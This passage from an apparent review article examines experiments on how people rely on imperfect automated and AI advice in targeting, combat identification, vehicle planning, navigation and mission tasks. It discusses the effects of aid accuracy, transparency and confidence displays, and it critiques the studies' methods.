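The table shows how often each of the two genetic groups decided correctly in blocks of 50 trials without advice, 50 with perfect advice and 200 with 80% accurate advice. The groups differ in the activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine into another brain chemical, norepinephrine.

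| | Lower enzyme activity | Higher enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Advice always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Advice 80% accurate, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Advice 80% accurate, trials with right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Advice 80% accurate, trials with wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Participants could have scored 100% in the second block by copying every recommendation, but they got about 6% of the decisions wrong. In the third block, they got about 9% of the decisions with correct advice wrong. They may have become warier of the aid after seeing it fail, or been tired, since the third block was long and always came last.

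Most of the mistakes in the third block came on trials with correct advice. A participant with higher enzyme activity made about 15 mistakes on the 160 trials with correct advice and about 10 on the 40 with wrong advice. Some of the 15 may have been slips or timeouts, so they can't all count as under-reliance. But an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice would miss more than half of this group's mistakes.

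At the same group's unaided error rate, a participant would have made 28 mistakes on the 160 trials with right advice and 7 on the 40 with wrong advice. Right advice therefore seems to have prevented about 13 mistakes, and wrong advice seems to have added about 3. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

Both groups decided faster with advice than without it, though practice may again explain part of the difference. They were slower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so at least some participants must have noticed a problem, even if they did not always find the right answer within the ten seconds.

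Participants could also check a recommendation by clicking a button that displayed the distances between the recommended units and the headquarters. They almost never did so with the always-right aid, although the researchers had told them it was not perfect. A general warning evidently did little to make people check an aid that had not yet made a mistake.

In the third block, both groups rarely checked correct recommendations, but the group with lower enzyme activity checked wrong ones more than twice as often as the other group. Participants could not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so those who used the button more on wrong ones had presumably already spotted a problem on the map. Button clicks therefore measured how often people followed up a suspicion, and did not include checks made by looking at the map. The button also showed distances only for the recommended units,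 so it could help people spot a bad pairing but not find a better one.

People who checked more trusted the aid less, with a correlation of −0.64. The paper says the group with lower enzyme activity trusted the aid less on trials with wrong advice. But participants rated their trust only once after each block, so the ratings describe their view of the aid as a whole.

The two genetic groups performed almost identically when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the group with lower enzyme activity was 11 points more accurate and also faster. Parasuraman and colleagues think its members may be better at updating information in working memory, which would leave them more time to consider a recommendation, but the study did not test working memory.

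It is too early to build on this finding. Each group had only 50 people, whom the researchers picked from 795 volunteers because they carried two copies of the relevant variant at both sites examined. Most people presumably have a more mixed combination, which the experiment did not test. The paper also describes the groups' overall difference in accuracy as not significant, although the test statistic it prints would narrowly pass the usual threshold. The researchers want larger replications before anyone uses genes to select or train operators, and note that studies linking another dopamine gene to working memory have produced weak and inconsistent results.

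The results from the first two blocks and the general effect of wrong advice don't depend on the genetic explanation, but they are affected by who took part. Half the participants came from each of two unusual genetic groups, so averaging the table's two columns would not give a good estimate for the general population.

### Telling users how accurate the system is

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) examined whether users do better when an aid's reliability is given as a number than when it is described vaguely, as in "highly but not perfectly reliable". Combat identification means telling friends from enemies before shooting. The aid they studied sends a signal to a soldier's target and reports a friend if a working transponder answers. If it gets no answer, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian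 or a friend with a broken transponder.

How a soldier should treat "unknown" depends on how often transponders fail. Suppose a soldier meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, and 25 of the friends have broken transponders. The device reports "unknown" for 125 people, 100 of whom are enemies, so "unknown" means an enemy 80% of the time. If 50 of the friends have broken transponders, the figure falls to 67%.

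The soldier can combine this with what he sees, such as a uniform or a weapon. If he considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, then at 80% he should hold fire only when what he sees is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. At 67%, it needs to be only more than twice as likely. If he thinks shooting a friend is worse than missing an enemy, he should hold fire on weaker evidence. He can't work out how strong the evidence needs to be without some idea of the failure rate.

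Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people do a simulated identification task with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured how far the aid changed participants' response bias, which is how ready they were to treat a target as hostile. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who didn't.

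The reason for this is less clear from the same experiment. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance. With only 24 participants, a real connection could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that correcting people's estimates of a system's accuracy will correct how much they rely on it.

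An experiment by Merritt and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, had a similar result. It found no evidence that people who adjusted their view of an aid's reliability as it changed did the task better or caught more of the aid's failures. An accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so it probably helps most when users have separate evidence to combine with the advice, as the soldier does when he can see his target.

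### The accuracy below which advice does harm

If people can't ignore a poor aid, there must be some level of accuracy below which they would be better off without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find that level in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* by pooling results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. They compared each aid's accuracy with how much better or worse people did with it than without it. The benefit disappeared at an accuracy of about 70%, which is the basis for the 70–75% threshold that Zhang and colleagues cite.

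An average like this can hide large differences between tasks, such as how well people do alone. Suppose people follow 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice in a task with two options. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, people who get 70% right alone then break even with an aid that is right 50% of the time. The break-even point rises to 75% for people who get 80% right alone and 100% for people who get 90% right. It also changes if people follow less of the wrong advice or have more than two options.

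Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which students judged shapes, partly test the pooled estimate. According to that estimate, the 82% accurate aid they used should help and the 50% accurate aid should hurt.

When each aid had its own session, accuracy differed very little between conditions. On difficult shapes, people were about one percentage point more accurate with the 82% aid than without help, though the data were compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about three points. With the 50% aid, they were roughly one point less accurate than without help. On easy shapes, accuracy in all conditions was within a point.

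When the aids appeared in random order, the 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes. The 50% aid made no significant difference, although scores were again slightly lower with it. On easy shapes, neither aid affected accuracy.

An aid well below the supposed threshold did little damage to accuracy, and one well above it helped only when the task was hard. This suggests that the threshold is a poor rule for deciding whether to buy a particular system, though it doesn't refute Wickens and Dixon, since one simple task can depart from an average of many. The students could see the shape, and constant feedback helped them learn how good each aid was. An officer who can't inspect the evidence might be unable to ignore a bad aid with so little loss of accuracy.

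In both experiments, students answered significantly more slowly with the 50% aid than without help, although it barely reduced how often they decided correctly.

### A map game with advice worse than the players

Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, tested advice that was far worse than what people could do alone. More than 400 people recruited online played a game about drilling for oil. Players choose locations on a map under uncertainty, though the task isn't military. The game measures both performance and time.

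Each map had 1,024 cells, and players chose 25 of them to drill. Drilling a cell revealed its oil yield. Players lost points for drilling in forest, which they could see on the map. Neighbouring cells had similar yields, so players could look for a rich area and then exploit it. Everyone played three maps of different difficulty. A control group of 27 people played without advice, and the others saw a recommended cell before each choice.

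The recommendations came from a real machine-learning model. To make less accurate versions, the researchers shifted the model's recommended cell by a random distance. Because no single cell was "correct", each version's accuracy is better measured by the score it would have earned by itself than by its share of correct recommendations. The table compares that score with the score of the players who used that version. The figures are medians per drill, out of a maximum of 100.

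| Version of the aid | Aid alone | Players with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 33 | 70 |
| Medium accuracy | 48 | 75 |
| High accuracy | 74 | 77 |

Players without advice had median scores of 80, 66 and 61 on the easy, medium and hard maps, which average 69. This is only a rough baseline for the table, but it suggests that even the worst aid did not lower scores. Players with that aid mostly ignored it, drilling about as far from its recommendations as if the two locations had been unrelated. With the better versions, they drilled closer to the recommended cells.

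Players with the best aid scored higher than either the aid alone or unaided people, partly because they drilled fewer bad cells. The paper's figures for the aid conflict, so the size of the players' lead over it is uncertain, though they come out ahead on either set. The paper gives the aid a median of 74 across all maps but medians of 69, 65 and 60 on the individual maps, and an overall median can't be higher than all three.

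Solans and colleagues conclude that people behaved mostly rationally and showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. This finding fits the game, where players learned the result of every choice within a second or two. A targeting staff may wait days for a damage assessment, so it would be risky to expect the same behavior from them.

The players' opinions of the aid reflected its accuracy less well than their behaviour did. On a 40-point questionnaire about trust and acceptance, the median ratings of the three versions differed by less than 5 points. Many players gave moderate ratings to an aid they had been ignoring. An armed force that relied on user surveys to check whether a system worked could easily miss a serious fault.

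In some conditions, the aid did not account for the cost of drilling in forest, and the researchers told players so. Scores were only one to three points lower than with an aid that included this cost. Players could see the forest and correct for the omission, which may explain the small difference. The researchers warned every player who had this aid, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped.

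The map game and the shape task also differ in where advice helped most. In the shape task, the 82% aid helped only on difficult shapes. In the map game, advice raised the median score by 8 points on the easy map, 5 on the medium map and 1 on the hard map, possibly because the game's model also did worse on the maps that people found hard. A scripted aid can be just as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones, so it helps most where people do badly. If real systems are less accurate on the cases their users find hard, experiments with scripted advice will overstate how much real advice helps on those cases.

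### Aids with steady or varying accuracy

Two aids with the same average accuracy can affect their users differently. One might be right 80% of the time throughout, while another alternates between long stretches of 100% and 60%. The review *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that users made more automation-bias errors with aids of consistent accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied.

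A likely reason is that people settle into a routine when their aid's accuracy is steady. In the targeting task, the participants who almost never checked the always-right aid had settled into that routine within 50 trials. People whose aid has recently performed badly have more reason to keep checking it, even after it recovers.

If so, experiments with fixed accuracy may exaggerate how often people would follow wrong advice from a system whose accuracy varies with the weather or enemy deception. But they may be a good guide to how people would use a system that works steadily for months and then meets a situation its designers did not expect. Planting a few known errors in training would give users some of the alertness that an erratic system produces. Making the system itself erratic would probably do more harm than good, because of the extra errors.

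Lyell and Coiera also argue that automation bias depends on how complex it is to check the advice. They found this bias in studies where people had only one task, contrary to a common view that it arises only when people are doing several at once. The targeting task fits their argument only loosely. Its participants had a single task and could check the advice fairly easily by pressing a button, but they had just ten seconds, and many accepted wrong recommendations without pressing it.

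### Why advice doesn't always save time

Advice made people faster in the targeting tasks but slower in the map game. Players without advice finished a map in 37 seconds on average, and players with advice took 55. Each map had 25 drills, so the time per decision rose from about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds. The standard deviation also more than doubled, from 18 to 40 seconds, so some players must have spent much longer than others thinking about the advice.

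Players gained between 1 and 8 points per drill for this extra time. The game did not penalize slowness, so they had little reason to hurry. With a time limit, the trade-off would look worse, because an unaided player working at the usual pace could have drilled about 12 more cells in the time an aided player needed for 25.

The shape task gives a similar result on a smaller scale. Besides average response times, Zhang and colleagues used a measure called the capacity coefficient, which compares the whole distribution of response times with and without advice:

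C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

Here F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. If people have made 50% of their responses by time t without advice and 60% with it, C is 0.69 / 0.51, or about 1.4. A value above 1 means that people work more efficiently with the advice, a value of 1 means that it makes no difference, and a value below 1 means that they work less efficiently with it.

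When the suggestions were right, the coefficient did not differ reliably from 1 in either experiment, so even good advice brought no overall gain in efficiency. When the suggestions were wrong, it fell below 1 for easy shapes in the first experiment and more generally in the second. With the 82% aid in the first experiment, wrong suggestions slowed responses by an average of 77 milliseconds on difficult shapes and 50 on easy ones, compared with right suggestions. These delays are trivial in themselves, but they show that people spend time resolving a disagreement with the machine.

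The difference between these tasks and the targeting tasks probably comes from how long the decision takes without advice. Judging a shape takes under about a second and choosing the next place to drill takes about 1.5 seconds, so advice can save hardly any time. Comparing the distances between three enemies and six artillery units takes longer, and a recommendation lets people skip most of the comparisons. This explanation is untested, because no experiment described here varied only the length of the unaided decision.

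A person who checks a recommendation by solving the whole problem again will take at least as long as they would without advice, plus the time it takes to read the recommendation. Advice saves time only if people skip some of their own work or have a quicker way to check. When decisions are faster in a trial, readers therefore need to know which checks the users skipped and whether those checks would have caught the wrong recommendations.

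Time pressure makes this harder. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid still performed worse than the aid alone, so they would have done better to copy it. Copying is the better choice only when the aid is better than its users, which was not true in the map game.

### Civilian participants and scripted errors

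The older targeting studies used scripted aids and mostly civilian participants. A civilian who has just learned the rules of engagement may miss a bad recommendation that an artillery officer would easily spot. But an officer may be used to acting quickly on what a system reports, and has far more to lose from a wrong decision than a volunteer in an experiment. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters more.

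Experience doesn't seem to protect people fully from automation bias. Parasuraman and colleagues note that earlier research found it in experts such as airline pilots as well as in novices. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, studied air traffic controllers, whose job somewhat resembles tracking contacts in air defence. The controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance got significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. There was also a weak trend towards worse performance when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms.

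The controllers felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. This is one of the few results on confidence from this kind of research, but it concerns their general ability to do the job alone, not how sure they were of each decision. Seeing a machine fail may remind professionals that they can manage without it, which would be healthy. Alternatively, a reliable machine may make them doubt skills they still have, which would be a problem if it broke down.

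*The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (2008) reports an experiment with 60 simulated command-and-control teams, each made up of one person and two software agents. It starts from the observation that many failures of real systems are systematic. A system might, for instance, misidentify most vehicles under camouflage netting but identify nearly everything else correctly. Its users could learn to distrust it in that situation and rely on it elsewhere. An experiment that only fixes the aid's accuracy at 80% and scatters scripted errors across trials gives participants no such pattern, so it can't show how well they would learn one.

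## Simulated mission planning with reliable, unreliable and explained advice

A planning aid can display the figures behind each recommendation, so users can look for mistakes directly instead of learning from experience when to distrust it. Researchers have tested whether people use these displays to catch bad advice, mostly with students choosing vehicles or manoeuvres in simple simulations.

### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

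*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports an experiment in which 193 students and other volunteers each planned 120 missions for uninhabited vehicles (drones and their equivalents on land and water). They had 60 seconds per mission to choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, detectability and fuel use. The weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. In one, for example, fuel use and detectability counted for 40% each and travel time for 20%.

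Hazards such as thunderstorms complicated the comparison. Four appeared on every map, but only those on a vehicle's path changed its figures. An aid called the Recommender did the arithmetic and offered one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. When it made a scripted error, it either missed a relevant hazard or got the size of the hazard's effect wrong.

Half the participants used an aid that was 65% accurate, and the other half used one that was 90% accurate. Any faulty information counted as an error, even if the recommended plan was right.

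The researchers also varied transparency. The medium display showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on each factor. The high display also showed the hazards the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm, people with the high display could see that the storm's symbol was missing, while those with the medium display saw only a wrong total and had to redo the sum to find out why.

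Participants had to choose a plan and state whether the aid's information was accurate. They then rated their confidence in their choice from 1 to 10 and learned whether they and the aid had been right.

### What better advice changed

| | 65% accurate aid | 90% accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 93% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
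| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 3.14 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Accuracy had no significant overall effect on how often participants rejected a wrong plan, or on their confidence.

Some of the difference in trust may come from the instructions. The researchers told half the participants that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the other half that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. The two groups also had different experiences with the aid, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of experience.

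The researchers analysed confidence ratings and decision times only for correct decisions. People who chose correctly felt about equally sure with either aid. The analysis does not show whether the better aid made people surer of their wrong decisions, which would be more worrying.

The lack of an effect on wrong plans is surprising, because people in the targeting experiments were more likely to follow an aid's wrong advice when the aid made fewer errors. But the 90% accurate aid recommended a wrong plan on at most 12 of its 120 missions, too few to estimate precisely how often people rejected wrong plans.

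### What the extra detail changed

Participants with the high display accepted the right plan and judged the information correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the medium display. They also made correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds rather than 18.0, although they had more to look at. The researchers credit the use of symbols and bar graphs, since other experiments had mostly explained the advice in text.

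The benefit was larger for the poor aid. With the medium display, when the aid's plan was right, people did clearly worse with the 65% accurate aid than with the 90% accurate one. With the high display, the gap was too small to be statistically significant. This makes sense if people were using the detail, because someone who can see that the aid has counted every hazard correctly has a reason to accept its plan, even if the aid failed on the previous mission.

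The researchers describe this as less under-reliance, but their scoring was unusually strict. They counted participants as having failed if they picked the right plan but overlooked a harmless error in the information. The less accurate aid presumably made more such errors, so part of the improvement may have come from participants spotting them more often. An earlier experiment cited by the researchers, which used a simulated drone swarm, also varied both accuracy and transparency and found no such interaction.

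Extra detail had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong plans. People with the high display rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the 65% accurate aid, but only 65% of those from the 90% accurate aid. People with the medium display rejected 67% of the 90% accurate aid's wrong plans, so those who could see its errors on the high display were no better at catching them.

The researchers suspect that people with the better aid had stopped examining its figures closely. But they did not track eye movements, so they couldn't rule out that people looked at the figures and misunderstood them. The 11-point gap between the two aids is also weak evidence. It was significant in a planned comparison, but it was not significantly larger with the high display than with the medium one.

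### Fewer right plans rejected, as many wrong plans accepted

A follow-up experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), removed the doubt about scoring by counting any accepted right plan as a success. It gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time, which is at the upper end of the rough threshold below which aids may do more harm than good. Each student did half the missions with a detailed display and half with one that showed little more than how important each factor was.

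The table shows how many mistakes of each kind people made per 100 missions, calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates and the aid's accuracy.

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Mistakes on missions with right advice, per 100 missions | 10.5 | 6.75 |
| Mistakes on missions with wrong advice, per 100 missions | 7 | 6.75 |
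| Correct decisions, per 100 missions | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

Nearly all of the improvement came from students accepting correct advice more often. They also did better than the aid alone, which would have scored 75%. It is less certain that the aid improved their choices. In 20 practice missions without it, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time, so the aid with little detail seems to have added nothing. With the detailed display, they scored three or four percentage points higher than in those missions, but practice could account for some of that gain.

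Tatasciore and colleagues also used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people distinguish right from wrong advice better, and a negative c means they lean towards agreeing with the aid.

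With the detailed display, people became better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15) but also readier to agree (c moved from −0.25 to −0.39). Their greater readiness to agree cancelled most of the improvement they would otherwise have made in rejecting wrong advice. Going by the average rates in the table, they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong recommendations if they had become as good at telling good advice from bad without becoming readier to agree.

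Leaning towards agreement made sense in this task. When an aid is right three times out of four and all mistakes are equally serious, the value of c that produces the most correct decisions is ln(1/3)/d′, or about −0.5 for these students. They leaned towards agreement slightly less than that.

More detail does not always help people tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at this and led them to reject fewer wrong recommendations.

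### Detail without a recommendation

If recommendations lead people to stop checking, designers could show only the aid's calculations. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 142 students with the same vehicle task. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. One group saw none of the aid's calculations, another saw its final scores, and another saw the scores and how the aid had adjusted them for hazards.

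Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89% and cut the average time for a correct decision from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. When students had recommendations, those who also saw calculations chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those who did not. Without recommendations, the calculations made no significant difference. A direct test of the difference between these two effects was not significant either, so the results don't establish that calculations help more when a recommendation comes with them.

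Students correctly judged whether the calculations were accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one. The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that recommendations discourage checking, but it is small.

These results seem to favour recommendations, but they are compatible with the targeting experiments, which favoured showing information when errors have serious consequences. The 89% is an average over right and wrong recommendations. In the vehicle task, leaving out the recommendation also didn't remove the error, because the same faulty calculation still appeared on the screen.

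More detail did not always make people faster. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without calculations, 19.9 with final scores only and 15.7 with the fuller version. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people decided faster with the detailed display than with one that had almost no detail. A likely reason for the difference is that Gegoff and colleagues asked everyone who saw calculations to judge whether they were accurate, while Tatasciore and colleagues asked only for a choice of vehicle. If so, the extra time comes from judging the information's accuracy, which many armed forces would want a human reviewer to do.

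### Showing the aid's confidence in its advice

An aid can also show how likely its advice is to be right. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, about half the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the researchers had explained meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. These figures were accurate, since in each half of the experiment the aid was right on 45 of 50 "highly confident" missions and 30 of 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

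Overall, the labels improved neither accuracy nor speed. Students paid attention to them, but losses on one kind of mission offset gains on the other.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The label raised or lowered students' trust in a whole category of recommendations, but didn't help them see which ones were wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to decide how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall accuracy, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

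### Following advice more without steering more safely

People can follow an aid more closely without making better decisions. In the two ship-navigation experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), students steered a ship to avoid colliding with another. An aid called Caskade recommended a turn 16 seconds into each scenario, leaving them eight seconds to act. The researchers measured how often students followed the advice and, to assess their decisions, how close the ships came to each other. They asked about trust at the end but did not report decision times or students' confidence in their own decisions.

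The students had learned that a ship giving way should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, people had often ignored Caskade's recommendations to turn left. For the first new experiment, with 72 students, the researchers built the right-turn rule into Caskade's calculations and told the students that it took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency. Caskade's advice was correct in 28 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn.

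The students followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left. The researchers compare this with 48% in the earlier experiment and conclude that the explanation worked. But elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier rate for left turns as 63%, perhaps for a different set of trials, and 61% is not an increase on that. The two experiments also had different participants, and the aid had changed, so even a real increase might not be due to the explanation.

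The paper is inconsistent about whether the explanation improved safety. According to the abstract and the results of the first experiment, it improved performance. But according to the general discussion, which covers both experiments, the ships passed at about the same distance as in the earlier experiment, and the prediction of better performance failed. The researchers suggest that Caskade was only slightly better than a person alone, in which case following it more often would bring little benefit.

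The second experiment tested a confidence score, which half of the 56 students saw as a percentage next to each recommendation. Caskade was right on 24 of 32 turns. Students with the score followed 75.3% of recommendations, and those without it followed 72.2%. When the advice was right, the ships passed at a distance of 50.0 pixels with the score and 47.8 without it. Trust averaged 7.2 out of 10 with the score and 8.1 without it. None of these differences was significant. The researchers had expected the score to help, because a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens had found that various forms of transparency brought a large average gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed.

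The score itself may be part of the reason:

| Difficulty of the scenario | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

Caskade was never wrong on easy scenarios and was wrong on about four in ten hard ones, but the score differed by at most 15 points between the two, so a student who took the numbers literally would have treated both kinds of advice almost the same way.

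Students seem to have noticed the difference anyway. They followed 81% of recommendations on easy scenarios, 73% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones. The researchers think students learned from feedback that Caskade failed more often on hard problems. As with the confidence labels in the vehicle task, this wariness extended to good advice. Students followed correct recommendations less often on hard scenarios than on medium ones.

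The distance between ships may also be a poor measure of a correct decision here. When Caskade was wrong, students who followed its advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels, and those who rejected it passed at about 21. Following wrong advice appears to have been much safer than rejecting it, and the researchers don't explain why. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if it had a bad combined score for safety, efficiency and the right-turn rule, so a "wrong" turn may sometimes have been the safer one. The table might also contain an error. Either way, these distances aren't evidence that students benefited from catching Caskade's mistakes.

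### A Mars landing with a perfect or a poor AI

A designer can give people more information about the situation instead of explaining the machine's reasoning. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked online participants without relevant experience to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to execute or abort a probe's landing. The mission isn't military, but approving or stopping a machine-generated plan is a common task in a headquarters.

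Each participant judged 10 landings, without a time limit, using advice from an "AI Mission Computer" whose answers were scripted. The advice was right on every landing for 90 participants and on 60% of landings for another 90. Each participant saw only one level of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when an AI gets worse.

Participants in four of the six groups at each accuracy level first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's entry angle. They judged whether conditions were safe and then saw the AI's judgement. The other two groups skipped this step. Everyone then studied six charts of the proposed trajectory and made an initial decision. They made a final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

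This is how often participants agreed with the AI before they saw its recommendation:

| | Without situation information | With situation information |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 100% of landings | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| AI right on 60% of landings | 60–75% | 55–70% |

Only the difference with the perfect AI was statistically significant. Because that AI was always right, greater agreement with it meant that the information had improved people's own judgement. After people saw the recommendation, agreement was around 90% with or without the information, because those without it often switched to the AI's answer.

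With the 60% accurate AI, situation information had no significant effect on agreement, either before or after people saw the recommendation. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless treat the move towards 60% as a sign of better calibration, on the grounds that people should ideally agree with such an AI 60% of the time. But people can agree at that rate and still judge badly. Here are three imaginary participants who each agree with the AI on 6 of 10 landings:

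| | Right recommendations accepted (of 6) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 4) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Participant B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Participant C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

On landings where the AI was wrong, situation information significantly reduced people's final agreement with the AI, which fell towards 40%. On landings where it was right, agreement rose towards 100%. If people had reached exactly those levels, they would have agreed with the AI on 76% of all landings, well above the supposed ideal, and still been right on 84%.

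The design favoured the groups with situation information in two ways. The AI failed only in particular weather, which the other groups could not see. Its judgement of the conditions was also always right, even when its recommendation was wrong, so the informed groups received an extra piece of reliable advice. The result is good evidence that people catch more errors when they have relevant information of their own, but it does little to show whether explaining an AI's reasoning would have the same effect.

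Srivastava and colleagues also asked some participants to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or maybe, to make them think about it. The marking had no significant effect on agreement, and the participants who did it tended to report more mental demand and frustration.

The researchers conclude that situation information made people more confident in their own performance. They measured confidence with a question about perceived success in a workload questionnaire, not with a rating of each decision. When the AI was 60% accurate, the information had no significant effect on the answers. The researchers did not report how long decisions took.

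### Two AI advisers and delayed results

In the vehicle task, participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, but a commander often sees only the combined result of many decisions and several advisers. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this situation with a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They analysed data from 26 video game players after excluding four others.

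Each player commanded a carrier group with five aircraft and could send them to defend the carrier or attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, a program called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another called OffenseAI how many to use in attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after launch, so sending all five at once left nothing for later. A player's score depended on the damage to each carrier. Players saw a running score during play and a final score at the end, with negative results shown as zero.

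The researchers used fully trained versions of both AIs in the medium and hard games and poorly trained versions in the easy ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of bad advice from that of an easy game. Players also tended to score highest with the poorly trained AIs, which gave them a misleading impression of how good the advice was.

The advice was not ideal anyway. According to Parakh and Feigh, DefenseAI tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, while players scored best when they defended later and more gradually. OffenseAI favoured early attacks, but timing mattered less for attacks than for defence. A player who wanted to do better after a defeat should therefore have changed mainly how they followed DefenseAI's advice.

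Many players changed their attacks instead. After a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same approach to defence. They switched much less often after a good result. Parakh and Feigh infer that players wrongly blamed OffenseAI's advice and relied less on its advice to attack early, while still following the more damaging defensive advice. They suggest that players held aircraft back because they associated losing with too little defence.

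A player who holds aircraft back may have become more cautious without blaming OffenseAI. The researchers found that players shifted towards more defensive strategies after heavy losses. The order of the games may also explain some of the changes. Hard games usually went badly and came before medium or easy ones, while easy games usually went well and came before medium or hard ones. Because players could see the enemy's aircraft, they may sometimes have been reacting to the new game rather than to the last result.

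The standard for a correct adjustment is uncertain too. Parakh and Feigh identified the best defence from the scores in these games and did not prove it was optimal. To judge whether players should have followed or overridden the AIs, they used a sequence of recommendations from games the AIs had played alone as a benchmark. Once a player departed from that sequence, the situation changed and so did the AIs' advice.

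Half the players saw a confidence score with each recommendation. It reflected how strongly the AI preferred that action over others, not the chance that the action was right. Parakh and Feigh pooled the two halves and did not report whether the score made a difference. They also recorded decision times but did not analyse them. After every game, players rated their trust in each AI and reported whether either had given a completely wrong suggestion. Those answers would test much more directly whom players blamed, but the researchers have not yet analysed them.

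## Experiments in which people judge first and then hear the AI

In a judge-then-revise experiment, participants answer, hear a recommendation that is right or wrong, and then keep or change their answer. If the advice matches their first answer, participants have nothing to reject, which matters a good deal for the best-known experiment with future officers.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Respondents practised on five aircraft with no time limit, a clear picture and immediate feedback.

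Ten more aircraft followed, five easier and then five harder. Respondents now had only 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the picture was covered. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

After giving their first answer, respondents received a recommendation from a supposed team member. They were told that the team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or was still in testing. They could then change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

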